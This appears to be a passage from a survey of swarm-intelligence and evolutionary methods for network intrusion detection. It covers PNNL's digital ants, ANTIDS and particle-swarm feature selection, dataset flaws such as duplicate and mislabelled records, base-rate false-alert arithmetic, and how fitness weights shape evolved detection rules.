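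The lighter version from the University of California, Davis, in which each ant was a single packet, ran on campus computers and on DETER and ProtoGENI, two shared test networks where researchers can reserve machines. Haack and colleagues called these tests successful but reported no performance figures for them.

### Dividing a large network into enclaves

Crouse, White and colleagues (2011), in *Using Swarming Agents for Scalable Security in Large Network Environments*, acknowledged that a single swarm can cover only a network of limited size. To address this, they simulated dividing the network into smaller enclaves, which spread the ants more evenly over the machines and made the system respond faster.

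The grid's geometry may explain this. On a single grid of 100 by 100 machines, an ant can be up to 100 steps from a suspicious machine, even though the edges wrap round. Dividing the same 10,000 machines into 100 enclaves of 10 by 10 puts every ant in the affected enclave within 10 steps. A 15-step trail can mark up to 15% of the machines in a small enclave, but at most 0.15% of those on the large grid, where most ants will never come across it.

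The disadvantage is that ants in one enclave cannot follow a trail into another. If an intruder attacks a few machines in each of several enclaves, the Sergeants or their human Supervisors have to connect the incidents.

Small enclaves also weaken the case for pheromone. Fink and Oehmen wrote in 2012 that it made little sense to run the ants on fewer than about 100 machines, because even a sparse population soon fills such a network and no longer needs trails. Yet they expected real installations to use enclaves on the order of 100 machines. The 2009 trial network had 64 machines, which was below their limit. A useful experiment would compare trails with random wandering at several enclave sizes, to find the size at which the benefit of trails exceeds their overhead.

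### Up to 40,000 Sentinels on a supercomputer

PNNL next tested whether the software would run at the scale of a large company. The JADE version was cumbersome and routed its communications through a central point, so the team rewrote the system in Python. They ran it on the laboratory's computing cluster, which had 450 main nodes with 32 processor cores each.

Fink and Oehmen divided each node into as many as 400 lightweight virtual machines, each with its own Sentinel, so 100 nodes could imitate a network of 40,000 machines. They reported runs with 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 Sentinels, but elsewhere in the same report they gave the maximum as 20,000 and did not explain the difference.

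Each copy of the software typically used less than 1% of the processor's time. If this means 1% of one core, 400 copies would occupy at most about four of a node's 32 cores. Fink and Oehmen concluded that the ants could scale to moderate or large organisations. They also reported competition from other users of the cluster, a large outage, and the loss of the technician mainly responsible for measuring processor use, so the 1% figure is a rough indication of the load.

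Much of the difficulty came from imitating so many machines on one system. Starting 10,000 copies of Python at once brought the cluster down, and writing thousands of log files at once crashed its file system. A real network, with one Sentinel on each computer, would not have these problems.

Fink and Oehmen argued that the ants would do better in practice, because the test put all the Sentinels into one huge enclave. Other simplifications favoured the ants. The runs used only the ants that search for malware, with a single target file, a fixed set of patterns and no population rules, and the machines communicated over a supercomputer's internal network. An operator therefore cannot use the processor figure to work out how much processing a full set of ants would need on an office network.

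The team could not easily have tested the other types of ant in this way either, because all the Sentinels on one node shared the same hardware and would have read the same processor load. PNNL designed a simulation layer called the Backplane to give each virtual machine its own readings and to imitate the spread of a worm.

To make these readings realistic, the team measured ordinary activities on a small Linux machine with one processor core:

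| Activity | Processor load | Memory in use | Network connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 480–550 MB | 0 |
| Web browsing | up to 10% while reading, up to 70% while interacting | 670 MB | about 20 |
| Unpacking the Linux source code | 70% | 950 MB | 0 |
| Compiling the Linux kernel (its core) | 100% | 1,000 MB | 0 |

The table also shows how easily harmless work could attract ants. A programmer compiling the kernel uses the whole processor, a symptom that one of the eight Sensor types looks for. The simple Sentinels of 2012 might not have recognised this as normal. A test with a realistic mix of users could have measured how often such work caused false alarms.

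### The search for 97 fragments

The ants on the cluster searched for malware using MLSTONES, software that PNNL had based on a method for studying proteins. MLSTONES translates a program file into a string of letters like those biologists use for the amino acids in a protein, then looks for stretches that resemble known malware. Because the match need not be exact, an attacker cannot escape detection by changing a few bits of a file.

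The original version collected every file's string at a central database. The ants instead carried fragments of the known patterns to the files.

The cluster's operators did not permit malware on it, so Fink and Oehmen had the ants look for ordinary Windows program files instead, which were foreign to the cluster because it ran Linux. They placed one such file on a virtual network of up to 20,000 machines. In the run they presented as an example, the ants matched all 97 of the file's fragments within 35 seconds. Fink and Oehmen do not give the size of the network in that run.

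The researchers then changed how the software translated its patterns into letters, to imitate heavily altered malware. The ants still matched nearly half of the fragments. This is encouraging, but the test did not change the malware itself. An attacker who knows the method may concentrate on rewriting the parts of a program that the ants recognise.

Using Windows files probably also made the search easier, because a Windows program differs from most of the files on a Linux machine. Malware on a Windows computer sits among thousands of harmless Windows programs, some of which may contain similar code. Finding 97 fragments of one planted file shows how well the ants find a known target. To measure false positives, the researchers would have to count the harmless files that also match.

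The target also stayed in place, whereas a worm could infect many more machines in 35 seconds, so the result does not show that the ants could find a worm before it spread. Fink and Oehmen wrote that only a trial against real malware that changes its form could determine how effective the method was.

### A delay that erased the trails

The cluster runs revealed a fault that the team had not expected from the simulations. The designers had worried that thousands of ants might overload the network they were protecting, so they made each ant wait one second at every machine. But each Sentinel handled ants one at a time, so the delays added up. If 60 ants were waiting at one machine, the last would leave about a minute after it arrived.

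Some ants took nearly a minute to reach the next machine, and by then the trails had faded. The delay limited network traffic but left the swarm unable to coordinate.

The team first tried adding ants, raising the density to between 10% and 30%, as much as ten times what the simulations had suggested. On a network of 20,000 machines, this meant 2,000 to 6,000 ants. The swarms formed again, but the queues became longer, especially around the target.

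Even at 30% density there is less than one ant for every three machines, so queues are unlikely where the ants are evenly spread. But successful trails draw ants to the same machines, where they form queues, so the swarm slowed itself down more as it worked better.

Fink and Oehmen then looked at how much processor time the ants used and found that the delay saved very little of it, so they removed the delay. As the team had hoped, the ants then covered the network more evenly at much lower densities, without significantly increasing the load on each machine.

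The repair was simple once the researchers knew the cause, but an attacker might be able to create similar congestion deliberately. The 2011 version could not recognise forged ants, so an intruder who flooded one Sentinel with them might delay the real ants until their trails disappeared. The population rules could help if they removed forged ants faster than new ones arrived, but the cluster runs did not test these rules.

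### Broad claims and missing parts

The researchers sometimes claimed more than their results supported. Haack and colleagues concluded in 2011 that their approach "has greatly enhanced the security of key, critical, interconnected infrastructures", but the experiments in their paper used prototypes and test networks. They listed trials on larger networks and against real-world attacks as future work. They also still had to build a complete interface between Supervisors and Sergeants and study whether people could use it.

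In 2012 Fink and Oehmen wrote that the rewritten system had proved that digital ants would work on real hardware at realistic scales. The cluster runs give this claim some support, but only for moving ants between many Sentinels. Fink and Oehmen also called the system "far from complete" and described it as a research prototype that was not ready for others to install.

In their summary, Fink and Oehmen say the project had integrated five technologies into the ants. One of these, "ambient collaboration", was meant to turn the questions that human analysts ask of their data into new ants, so that organisations could learn from one another without sharing private information. Later in the report, they acknowledged that they had designed this part but not implemented it.

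Fink and Oehmen wanted to add the missing swarm measure, population rules and advanced reasoning. They also wanted demonstrations at least ten times larger that included all the system's functions, because only these would let them state with measured confidence how well it worked. They were still planning to publish a paper comparing the ants with an intrusion detection system (IDS).

Fink and Oehmen noted in their abstract that the US National Security Agency gave the 2012 project technical guidance. They expected to run the ants next on their client's test network, where they thought the lessons from the cluster would be useful.

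### The electricity grid

The US Department of Energy funded a related project to adapt the ants to the electricity grid, which shared the work of building the 2012 prototype. The department's August 2012 fact sheet, *Bio-Inspired Technologies for Enhancing Cybersecurity in the Energy Sector*, lists the partners as PNNL, Wake Forest, Argonne National Laboratory and the research institute SRI International.

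The grid looked like a good match for small agents. It contains many simple devices, such as smart meters, and an attacker who found an unknown weakness in one model could use it against thousands of them. Much of the equipment is old, has little computing power and will stay in service for decades. A security program also must not slow the equipment down, because control messages have to arrive on time. The rewritten ants could run on microcontrollers, the small chips in such devices, so they met one of these requirements.

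The partners planned two phases of work. They would first consult experts, adapt the software to old equipment and test it in the laboratory. They would then try it on real hardware and in two large simulations, one in GridLAB-D, which simulates the electricity supply, and one in DETER, a facility for computer networks. The fact sheet lists faster identification of threats and better protection for old equipment among the expected results. No measurements from the simulations seem to have been published.

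Fink and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the approach could scale to infrastructures such as the smart grid. The cluster runs support this only in part. They showed that the software could manage many Sentinels, but not that it could work in a power network with slow connections, old devices and separate owners.

### The licence to Cynash

The best-documented step towards using digital ants outside the laboratory was a commercial licence. In *A Triple-threat against Cyberthreats* (2017), Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) announced that a new company, Cynash, had licensed digital ants, MLSTONES and a third PNNL invention, SerialTap. IP Group, a company that turns research into businesses, had funded Cynash to sell these technologies. IP Group had found them through a US Department of Homeland Security programme that introduces government inventions to investors.

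SerialTap is a device for old industrial equipment that communicates over serial lines, which are simple cable connections that predate modern networks. It copies the messages on the line and passes them to ordinary security software. It doesn't need a swarm, and customers can install the devices one at a time.

The deal won a national award for technology transfer in 2018. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Transfer of PNNL Suite of Cybersecurity Solutions to Cynash, Inc* (2018), Cynash had an exclusive licence for all three inventions and employed six people. Several potential clients, including the US Department of Defense, were interested in testing the technology, but neither their interest nor the award shows how well it performed.

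The products that followed were for serial lines. Cynash launched SerialTap in July 2018 (Cynash, 2018), and Power Systems Design's *Cynash's Cybersecurity Sensor is Commercially Available* (2019) reported an enterprise version the following April. Cynash then announced Cynalytic, which analyses the data SerialTap collects and was due to ship in July 2019. Cynash's chief executive, Richard Robinson, described Cynalytic in Power Systems Design as an intrusion detection system for serial communications. These launches did not include a product based on digital ants.

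Researchers elsewhere were still discussing the idea in 2019, when the conference paper *Digital Ant Mechanism and Its Application in Network Security* reviewed the design and looked for possible applications. The paper is listed in the online research library CPS-VO.

By October 2022 Robinson was running Cynalytica, a company that sold a device named SerialGuard to protect serial communications. COMPRESSORtech2's *Cynalytica expands into oil and gas industry* (2022) reported that the company had served the defence industry for several years and was now looking for customers in oil and gas. TahawulTech's *Cynalytica pioneers cybersecurity solutions for critical infrastructure protection* says the company's later platform passively monitors industrial control systems on both modern networks and serial lines.

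Cynash and Cynalytica appear to be connected, judging by their names and products, but it is unclear whether one became the other or what happened to the exclusive licence for the ants. There is no known public report of a customer using digital ants to defend a working network.

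## Can swarm algorithms tell attacks from normal traffic?

The digital ants travelled between machines. In another group of swarm methods, the "ants" or "particles" stay on one computer and search through recorded traffic data. Each record usually describes one connection, or flow, by features such as its duration, the number of bytes sent and the network service it used.

Kolias, Kambourakis and Maragoudakis surveyed swarm methods for intrusion detection in 2011. *Comparison of Swarm Intelligence-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lee and Kim, 2013) compared them under the headings of ant colony optimisation, particle swarm optimisation and ant colony clustering. Simulated ants can group similar records or build detection rules, while particle swarms are often used to select the features a detector should use.

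### How ANTIDS sorts records

Some ants collect their dead into heaps. In one laboratory experiment, worker ants gathered 1,500 scattered corpses into clusters within 26 hours. Vitorino Ramos and Ajith Abraham applied this behaviour to network records in *ANTIDS*.

The program places each record on a random cell of a grid whose edges wrap round. Simulated ants move over the grid, pick up records that differ from their neighbours and drop them beside similar ones. After a million time steps, similar records should lie close together.

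An ant's decision depends on how many records lie in the surrounding block of three by three cells (n) and how much its own record differs from each of them (d). The difference runs from 0 for identical features to 1 for the greatest difference in the data. For each neighbour, the program calculates

chance of picking up = (1 − c) × (d ÷ (0.3 + d))²

chance of dropping = c × (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + d))²

where c = n² ÷ (n² + 25) measures crowding. It then makes a random draw for each neighbour, and the ant acts if at least half of the draws succeed. An ant always picks up a record that has no neighbours.

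A record with five neighbours has a c of 0.5. If it differs greatly from all of them (d = 0.9), each draw has a 28% chance of success, and an ant that finds the record picks it up about 14% of the time. If the record closely resembles them (d = 0.05), an ant picks it up about once in 100,000 visits. An ant carrying a record drops it about 8% of the time among five similar records, but about once in a million times among five very different ones.

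The ants also leave digital pheromone, and they leave more of it where there are more records. An ant gives each neighbouring cell the weight

(1 + s ÷ (1 + 0.2s))³·⁵

where s is the amount of pheromone there. A cell with one unit has about eight times the weight of a cell with none, although the ant also takes into account how sharply it would have to turn. The pheromone keeps the ants from wasting time in empty parts of the grid.

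These rules don't define an attack, so Ramos and Abraham mixed 5,092 training records, whose labels the program knew, with the 6,890 test records. Once the ants had finished, the program gave each test record the majority label of the three nearest training records on the grid.

### ANTIDS against three other methods

The records came from a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors that MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each record had 41 features and belonged to one of five classes: normal traffic, probing for weaknesses, denial of service (overloading a machine), an outsider gaining access to a machine, or an ordinary user gaining administrator rights.

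Ramos and Abraham compared the ants with three other methods. A decision tree classifies a record through a series of tests on its features, a support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, and linear genetic programming evolves short programs of machine instructions. The table gives the percentage of test records in each class that each method labelled correctly using all 41 features.

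| Class | ANTIDS, all records at once | ANTIDS, in batches | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Linear genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70.52 | 99.64 | 99.64 | 99.64 | 99.73 |
| Probing | 71.73 | 98.29 | 99.86 | 98.57 | 99.89 |
| Denial of service | 83.39 | 99.98 | 96.83 | 99.92 | 99.95 |
| User gains administrator rights | 0.00 | 64.00 | 68.00 | 40.00 | 64.00 |
| Outsider gains access | 10.47 | 99.47 | 84.19 | 33.92 | 99.47 |

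The ant-based program ANTIDS did badly when it sorted all the records at once. It did much better when Ramos and Abraham ran it seven times, each time with all the training records and no more than 1,000 test records. In these batches, it was far better than the decision tree and the support vector machine at recognising outsiders who gained access. But linear genetic programming equalled or beat it in four of the five classes, and also beat it in four classes after a decision tree had cut the number of features to 12.

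Ramos and Abraham attributed the poor first result partly to the large grid that so many records required. But each batch still contained about 6,000 records, roughly half as many as the full run. The higher ratio of training to test records may have mattered more. Each batch had five training records for every test record, while the full run had fewer than one, so a test record in a batch was much more likely to end up near a reliable label.

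The scores for users who gained administrator rights mean little, because the test contained only 25 such records, so 64% and 68% differ by one record. The support vector machine scored 59% and linear genetic programming 68.26% in this class with 12 features, but neither score is possible with 25 records. Ramos and Abraham may have averaged several runs or used a different test set for these methods, since they adapted some of the comparison figures from earlier papers.

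The results also depended on where the records started. When Ramos and Abraham placed the training records in separate zones for each class instead of scattering them, accuracy fell to between 40% and 72%.

Ramos and Abraham argued that ANTIDS could process live traffic and adapt to new kinds of attack without retraining. Their experiment tested neither claim. They reported no processing times, and the training and test records came from the same five classes.

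### Rules built by ants

Ant colony algorithms can also produce rules that an analyst can read, such as "if the service is remote login and the number of failed passwords is high, label the record an attack". The best-known method is Ant-Miner, which Parpinelli, Lopes and Freitas published in 2002.

In Ant-Miner, each ant begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It favours conditions that separate the classes well in the training data and those with more pheromone. It stops when any further condition would leave too few matching records. The program then removes conditions that do not help and scores the rule:

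quality = share of attacks that the rule matches × share of other records that it leaves alone

A rule that matches 80% of attacks and 1% of normal records scores 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. The program adds pheromone to the conditions in a good rule, so later ants are more likely to use them. When the ants converge on one rule, or enough ants have built rules, the program saves the best rule, removes the training records it covers and starts again on the rest. A genetic algorithm can search for the same kind of rule.

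The score has a weakness when attacks are rare. A rule that matches 99% of attacks and 1% of normal records gets a near-perfect 0.98, but on a busy network that 1% could produce thousands of false alerts.

### Choosing features with a particle swarm

A detector with fewer features has less to measure and calculate. It may also become more accurate if the discarded features were misleading. But the number of possible selections doubles with each additional feature, so 46 features allow about 70 trillion.

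*PSO-DT based BagDT* describes a particle swarm search that chooses which of 46 features to use in detecting denial-of-service attacks on internet-connected devices. Each particle is a row of 46 zeros and ones, where a one means the detector uses that feature. To score a particle, the program trains a decision tree on the selected features and measures its accuracy. The search selected 19 features.

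Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, give the standard rule for a particle's pull towards the best positions found so far:

new velocity = w × old velocity + a × r₁ × (own best − position) + b × r₂ × (neighbours' best − position)

Here the designer chooses w, a and b, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. In the original method, the particle adds the new velocity to its position. This does not work for a choice between zero and one, so the velocity determines a probability instead. In *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025), this is the probability that the particle switches a feature on or off. In another common version, it is the probability that the feature is on, which equals 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is the velocity.

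Suppose a particle is not using the feature "connection duration", but its own best selection and its neighbours' best both include it. If the old velocity is 0.4, w = 0.7, a = b = 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, the new velocity is 0.28 + 0.75 + 1.2 = 2.23. The particle then has a 90% chance of using the feature.

When a swarm algorithm only selects features, an ordinary classifier then examines the traffic. A high score for such a "swarm-based" detector may therefore be due more to the classifier than to the swarm. To measure the swarm's contribution, researchers have to compare the detector's results with those of the same classifier using all the features and using features chosen by a simpler method.

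### Are the animal-named methods new?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to particle swarms, most of them named after animals. *AI-Enhanced Intelligent NIDS Framework* (2025) lists intrusion detectors that select features with cuttlefish, grey wolf and crow algorithms. *A systematic review of metaheuristics-based and machine learning-driven intrusion detection systems* (2025) adds algorithms named after sand cats, fireflies, capuchin monkeys and whales. A recent addition is the "Ant-Baby" optimiser in *Hybrid Ant-Baby Optimizer and BiLSTM framework for high-performance IoT intrusion detection*.

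Camacho-Villalón and colleagues restated six popular algorithms of this kind in ordinary mathematical terms, compared their parts with older methods, and found no new idea in any of them. The grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly and bat algorithms used concepts from particle swarm optimisation, and the antlion algorithm used concepts from evolution strategies, an early family of evolutionary methods. In the grey wolf algorithm, for instance, the "alpha", "beta" and "delta" wolves are the best solutions found so far, and the other wolves move towards a point between them.

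In *Beyond metaphors* (2026), the same three researchers, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, put the number of published algorithms based on such metaphors at more than 500. They complained that inventors often compare a new algorithm with outdated or badly tuned ones on easy problems. More than 90 researchers had signed an open letter asking journals to stop publishing metaphor-based papers that had no scientific value, but the number of algorithms kept growing. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues count ant colony optimisation among the few original methods, though Dorigo is not a neutral judge on that point because he helped to invent it.

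Benchmark tests support part of the criticism. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024) cites earlier studies in which many of these algorithms performed very similarly. Many also tended to search near the centre of the range of possible answers, which inflated their results on test problems whose best answer lay there.

Inventors of new algorithms often defend their work with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method is better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. They conclude that there is always room for another method. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reply that this misunderstands the theorems, which give no reason to expect a new metaphor to lead to a better method for any practical problem. Other inventors say that performance matters more than novelty. That is a reasonable standard for somebody who has to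 protect a network, but showing that an algorithm meets it requires fair comparisons.

*Mitigating Metaphors* (Lones, 2019) describes the most cited algorithms in plain terms and points out what they share with older methods, so that readers can judge the algorithms for themselves.

In intrusion detection, the main problem with giving similar swarm algorithms new names is confusion. A renamed particle swarm can still select useful features, but ten papers on algorithms named after ten different animals may amount to ten tests of nearly the same method, each on different data and against different alternatives.

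### Swarms against simpler ways of choosing features

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis*, used a bee-inspired algorithm to choose features from 65,532 firewall records. In the first version of their paper, they chose the features and measured accuracy on the same data, and did not notice that 8,362 records (12.8%) were exact copies of others. They now describe their original scores as too optimistic.

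The new test used 60% of the records for training, 20% for choosing features and the remaining 20% for a single final measurement. It was run both with and without the duplicate records. The bee algorithm selected between five and seven features. Without the duplicates, a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) was 99.90% accurate using seven features.

Han and colleagues also calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its identifications of that class that are correct. They averaged this score over the four classes, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. Feature selection raised the average by 8 to 19 percentage points in three of the six comparisons, but by only 0.2 to 1.5 points in the other three.

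The larger gains may be unreliable because the rarest class had only 54 records, about 11 of them in the final test. If the whole improvement came from this class, its own score must have risen by 32 to 76 points, and a handful of records could have caused that. Han and colleagues used a single random split of the data and warned that the smaller differences might not appear with a different split.

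Their result is also little evidence about swarms in particular, because they did not run a genetic algorithm or particle swarm with the same number of attempts. The original data had 11 features, which allow 2,047 selections, so a computer could have tried them all. The bee algorithm tried between 270 and 551 selections in each experiment. The four labels recorded what the firewall had done with a connection, such as allowing or denying it, so the detector learned to reproduce the firewall's decisions rather than to find attacks.

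*External Sinkhole Attack Detection in Large-Scale WSNs Using Metaheuristic Feature Selection* (2026) includes comparisons with simpler methods, which many studies omit. In a sinkhole attack on a wireless sensor network, a malicious device attracts traffic that should go elsewhere.

| Selection method | Features | Accuracy | Share of attacks found | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
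| None | 16 | 99.5% | 80% | 100% |
| Removing features that hardly vary | 13 | 99.5% | 80% | 100% |
| LASSO, a standard statistical method | 8 | 99.2% | 80% | 88.8% |
| Bee swarm | 8 | 99.7% | 90% | 100% |

The bee swarm scored best, and its detector needed less than half as much calculation per record as the detector that used all 16 features. But the percentages fit a test with ten attacks among about 400 records. If the test was that small, the bee swarm's detector caught one more attack than the detector that used every feature.

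Simple feature selection can work about as well as a swarm. In *Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest ranked 38 features by importance. A detector that used the top 15 scored 0.9744 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With all 38 it scored 0.9747, so a swarm would have almost no room to improve on the simpler method.

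Earlier results from a standard benchmark are similarly close. *Optimized intrusion detection for IoT networks using Cauchy–Gaussian hybrid evolutionary feature selection* cites 99.21% accuracy for a decision tree after a program repeatedly removed the least useful features, and 99.15% for a method that included the bat algorithm. The two results came from separate experiments, so they don't show which method is better.

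*Orchestrating machine learning models in a swarm architecture* describes a malware detector for small devices. Its designers rejected particle swarm and grey wolf feature selection because both needed too much computation and power, and used simple correlations instead. This objection is strongest if the device has to choose its own features repeatedly. It is weaker if engineers run the search once on a large computer, because the devices then only have to use the result.

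### Faults in the recorded traffic

Accuracies above 99% are common in this field, but many come from a few flawed data sets. The best-known example is KDD Cup 1999, derived from the same DARPA evaluation that ANTIDS used. Tavallaee, Bagheri, Lu and Ghorbani reported in 2009 that about 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. They released a cleaned version, NSL-KDD.

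If the same record is in both the training and the test data, a detector can classify it correctly just by memorising it. ANTIDS would benefit directly from such duplicates, because its ants tend to drop a record beside an identical one. Repeated records also give common attacks too much weight, since a detector that recognises one flood of identical packets can score thousands of successes.

Removing the copies doesn't make the traffic realistic. *Intrusion Detection with Machine Learning Using Open-Sourced Datasets* (2021) describes John McHugh's 2000 objection that data of this kind did not represent real networks, and that it might be impossible to simulate a data set that did.

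The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to improve on earlier datasets. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes it as 40 hours of traffic over five days, with encrypted connections and attacks that were recent at the time. A program called CICFlowMeter converted the packets into flows with about 80 features. Users later found duplicated features and packets, inconsistent times, wrongly assembled flows and faulty labels.

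Some of these errors came from how the Institute had made the data. According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), researchers found that the Institute had implemented one of the denial-of-service attacks incorrectly and that CICFlowMeter misinterpreted TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use. Other data sets made with CICFlowMeter may have similar faults.

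Engelen and colleagues published a corrected version of CICIDS2017, and Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially changed detectors' scores. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that further cleaning left 1.7 million unique flows, including 104 web attacks and 11 attacks using Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software. The final test had 32 web attacks, so each one changed the detection rate by about three percentage points.

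Even scores on the same data set may not be comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared how different papers used CICIDS2017 and found that no two had the same mix of classes. Some researchers merged several kinds of attack, and others left some out.

Another problem is leakage, where information about the test records reaches the detector before the test. Han and colleagues' first experiment had this fault because they chose features by accuracy on the same records they later used for scoring. ANTIDS had a milder form because Ramos and Abraham scaled each feature by its highest and lowest values across the training and test records combined, and the range of future traffic isn't available in real use.

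A detector can also learn shortcuts. If all the attacks in a recording came from three computers, the detector can score well by remembering their addresses. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites experiments by Sarhan and colleagues in which decision trees relied heavily on temporary details, such as port numbers and parts of addresses. The problem affected KDD Cup 1999, CICIDS2017 and two other common data sets.

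Automatic feature selection can make this worse. *SDNGuardStack* (2026) describes a detector whose designers ranked features by how much they revealed about a record's class. The flow's identification number ranked first, and the source and destination addresses were also in the top 15. That ranking used a statistical measure, but selection by a swarm could have the same problem. If the swarm's fitness function rewards only accuracy on one recording, it will keep any feature that identifies the attackers in that recording.

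Such a detector will probably do badly on another network, where the attackers have different addresses. Differences in normal behaviour are also a problem, because a volume of traffic that is suspicious in a small office may be normal in a data centre. In the firewall study, even the correct label for an identical connection could change, because another organisation's firewall may have different rules.

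A direct test would be to train a detector on one network and run it on another without retraining. Neither ANTIDS nor the firewall study included such a test. *A systematic review of metaheuristics-based and machine learning-driven intrusion detection systems* notes that some swarm-based detectors perform differently on different data sets, even when trained separately on each one.

### Twenty attacks in a million flows

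A detector may keep its accuracy on a new network and still be of little use, because attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic than in the benchmarks. In the cleaned version of CICIDS2017, about one flow in six is an attack. Suppose that an organisation's network carries a million flows a day and 20 of them are attacks. The detector finds 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows. The calculation is:

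true alerts = 20 × 0.99 = 19.8

false alerts = 999,980 × 0.01 = 9,999.8

Staff would receive about 10,020 alerts, and only one in about 500 would be genuine. If they spent five minutes on each, a day's alerts would take 835 hours to check. The same detector would look excellent on the benchmark:

| | Mix of traffic in cleaned CICIDS2017 | Rare attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per million flows | 164,600 | 20 |
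| True alerts | 162,900 | 20 |
| False alerts | 8,400 | 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95% | 0.2% |

The detector's accuracy does not reveal this problem, because it is 99% in both cases. A program that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy, 99.998%, on the network with 20 attacks.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one harmless flow in 50,000, for half of the alerts to be genuine. ANTIDS labelled 99.64% of normal records correctly when it worked in batches with all 41 features, so it wrongly flagged 0.36%, which would produce about 3,600 false alerts in a million flows.

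A small test cannot establish a false positive rate as low as 0.002%. ANTIDS had 6,890 test records. Even if all of them had been normal and it had flagged none, the test would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.04%, which is 20 times higher than 0.002%.

A second detector can reduce the number of false alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, checking the 10,020 alerts would leave about 20 true alerts and 100 false ones, which staff could manage. But two detectors trained on the same features of the same recording will often make the same mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alerts.

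## How is a network defence evolved, and how well do evolved defences work?

A genetic algorithm drops its weak candidates and breeds new ones from the rest, whereas a particle swarm moves all its candidates towards the best positions. Researchers have used genetic algorithms to evolve detection rules, whole programs, agent behaviour and the settings of the machines they wanted to protect. This kind of search can produce a defence that nobody had thought of, but it selects for whatever raises the score, so the result depends heavily on how the designers choose that score.

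### One rule over one generation

Take a rule that raises an alert when a computer causes at least 3 failed logins and contacts at least 2 other machines within a minute. Two numbers, (3, 2), describe it completely. Suppose a genetic algorithm starts with four random rules of this form and tries each on labelled records of 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events. The figures are invented, but the steps are the usual ones. The fitness function is

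score = attacks caught − 0.1 × false alerts

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alerts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 40 | 10 | 39 |
| (3, 2) | 90 | 600 | 30 |
| (20, 5) | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| (1, 1) | 98 | 3,000 | −202 |

In the selection step, the program keeps the two best rules, (10, 20) and (3, 2), as parents and discards the others. Crossover then swaps the parents' second numbers, which gives the children (10, 2) and (3, 20). The second child catches 70 attacks with 50 false alerts and scores 65, which is higher than either parent's score.

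Mutation makes small random changes. For example, it might turn (3, 20) into (3, 12), which catches 80 attacks with 90 false alerts and scores 71. It might also turn (10, 2) into (1, 2), which catches 93 attacks but raises 2,000 false alerts and scores −107. The new generation consists of the two parents and the two mutated children. The best score has risen from 39 to 71, and the next round of selection will remove the low-scoring child.

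The program repeats these steps for a set number of generations or until the scores stop improving. In *MFIRE-2*, a master's thesis on intrusion detection, Wilson (2012) compares this with hill climbing, which changes one element of a single candidate at a time and keeps the change if it helps. Hill climbing tends to get stuck at a candidate that no single change can improve, even when a much better one exists. A population can explore several regions of the search space at once, and crossover can combine parts of the candidates found there.

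A computer can tune a rule with two thresholds by trying every combination. If each threshold can be any whole number from 1 to 30, there are only 900 pairs. With 20 such thresholds there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ combinations, so some kind of selective search becomes necessary.

### How the score trades missed attacks against false alerts

The 0.1 in the fitness function means that missing one attack is as bad as raising ten false alerts. A different weight would have bred a different rule:

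| Rule | Score if a false alert costs 0.01 | Score if it costs 0.1 | Score if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | **84.0** | 30 | −510 |
| (3, 12) | 79.1 | **71** | −10 |
| (3, 20) | 69.5 | 65 | 20 |
| (10, 20) | 39.9 | 39 | **30** |

None of these rules is best for everyone. An organisation with plenty of analysts might want the first rule, while one with a single overworked administrator might want the last.

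The share of attacks in the traffic matters as much as the weight. Attacks made up about 1% of the invented records. If they made up only 20 in a million events, as in the earlier example, the winning rule (3, 12) would catch 16 of them and raise about 9,000 false alerts, for a score of −884. The cautious rule (10, 20) would score −92. A rule that never raised an alert would score higher than both, at 0, so a search on realistic traffic with this fitness function could well evolve such a rule.

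In *Improving Network Intrusion Detection by Means of Domain-Aware Genetic Programming*, Blasco, Orfila and Ribagorda complained that earlier researchers had applied evolutionary search to intrusion detection without regard to the nature of the problem. They based their own fitness function on research into how to evaluate intrusion detectors.

Designers can also avoid fixing a weight in advance by using a multi-objective search, which scores missed attacks and false alerts separately and keeps every rule that no other rule beats on both. The search would keep all four rules in the second table, because each rule that catches more attacks also raises more false alerts. A person can then choose among them.

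### The Purdue plan to breed monitoring programs

In the example, evolution could change only the numbers in a rule. Genetic programming also changes the rule's structure. Crosbie and Spafford wanted to use it for the agents in their Purdue design. These agents broadcast reports of suspicious activity, which add up until one agent alerts the operator.

Each agent would be a small program structured as a tree. In Crosbie and Spafford's simplest example, the agent examines every packet that reaches its machine and broadcasts a suspicion if the packet is not addressed to that machine. They conceded that this might not be useful by itself. In a second example, the agent broadcasts a suspicion if a packet is going to an address outside the local part of the network, and another if that packet also uses port 520, which carries the updates that tell routers where to send traffic.

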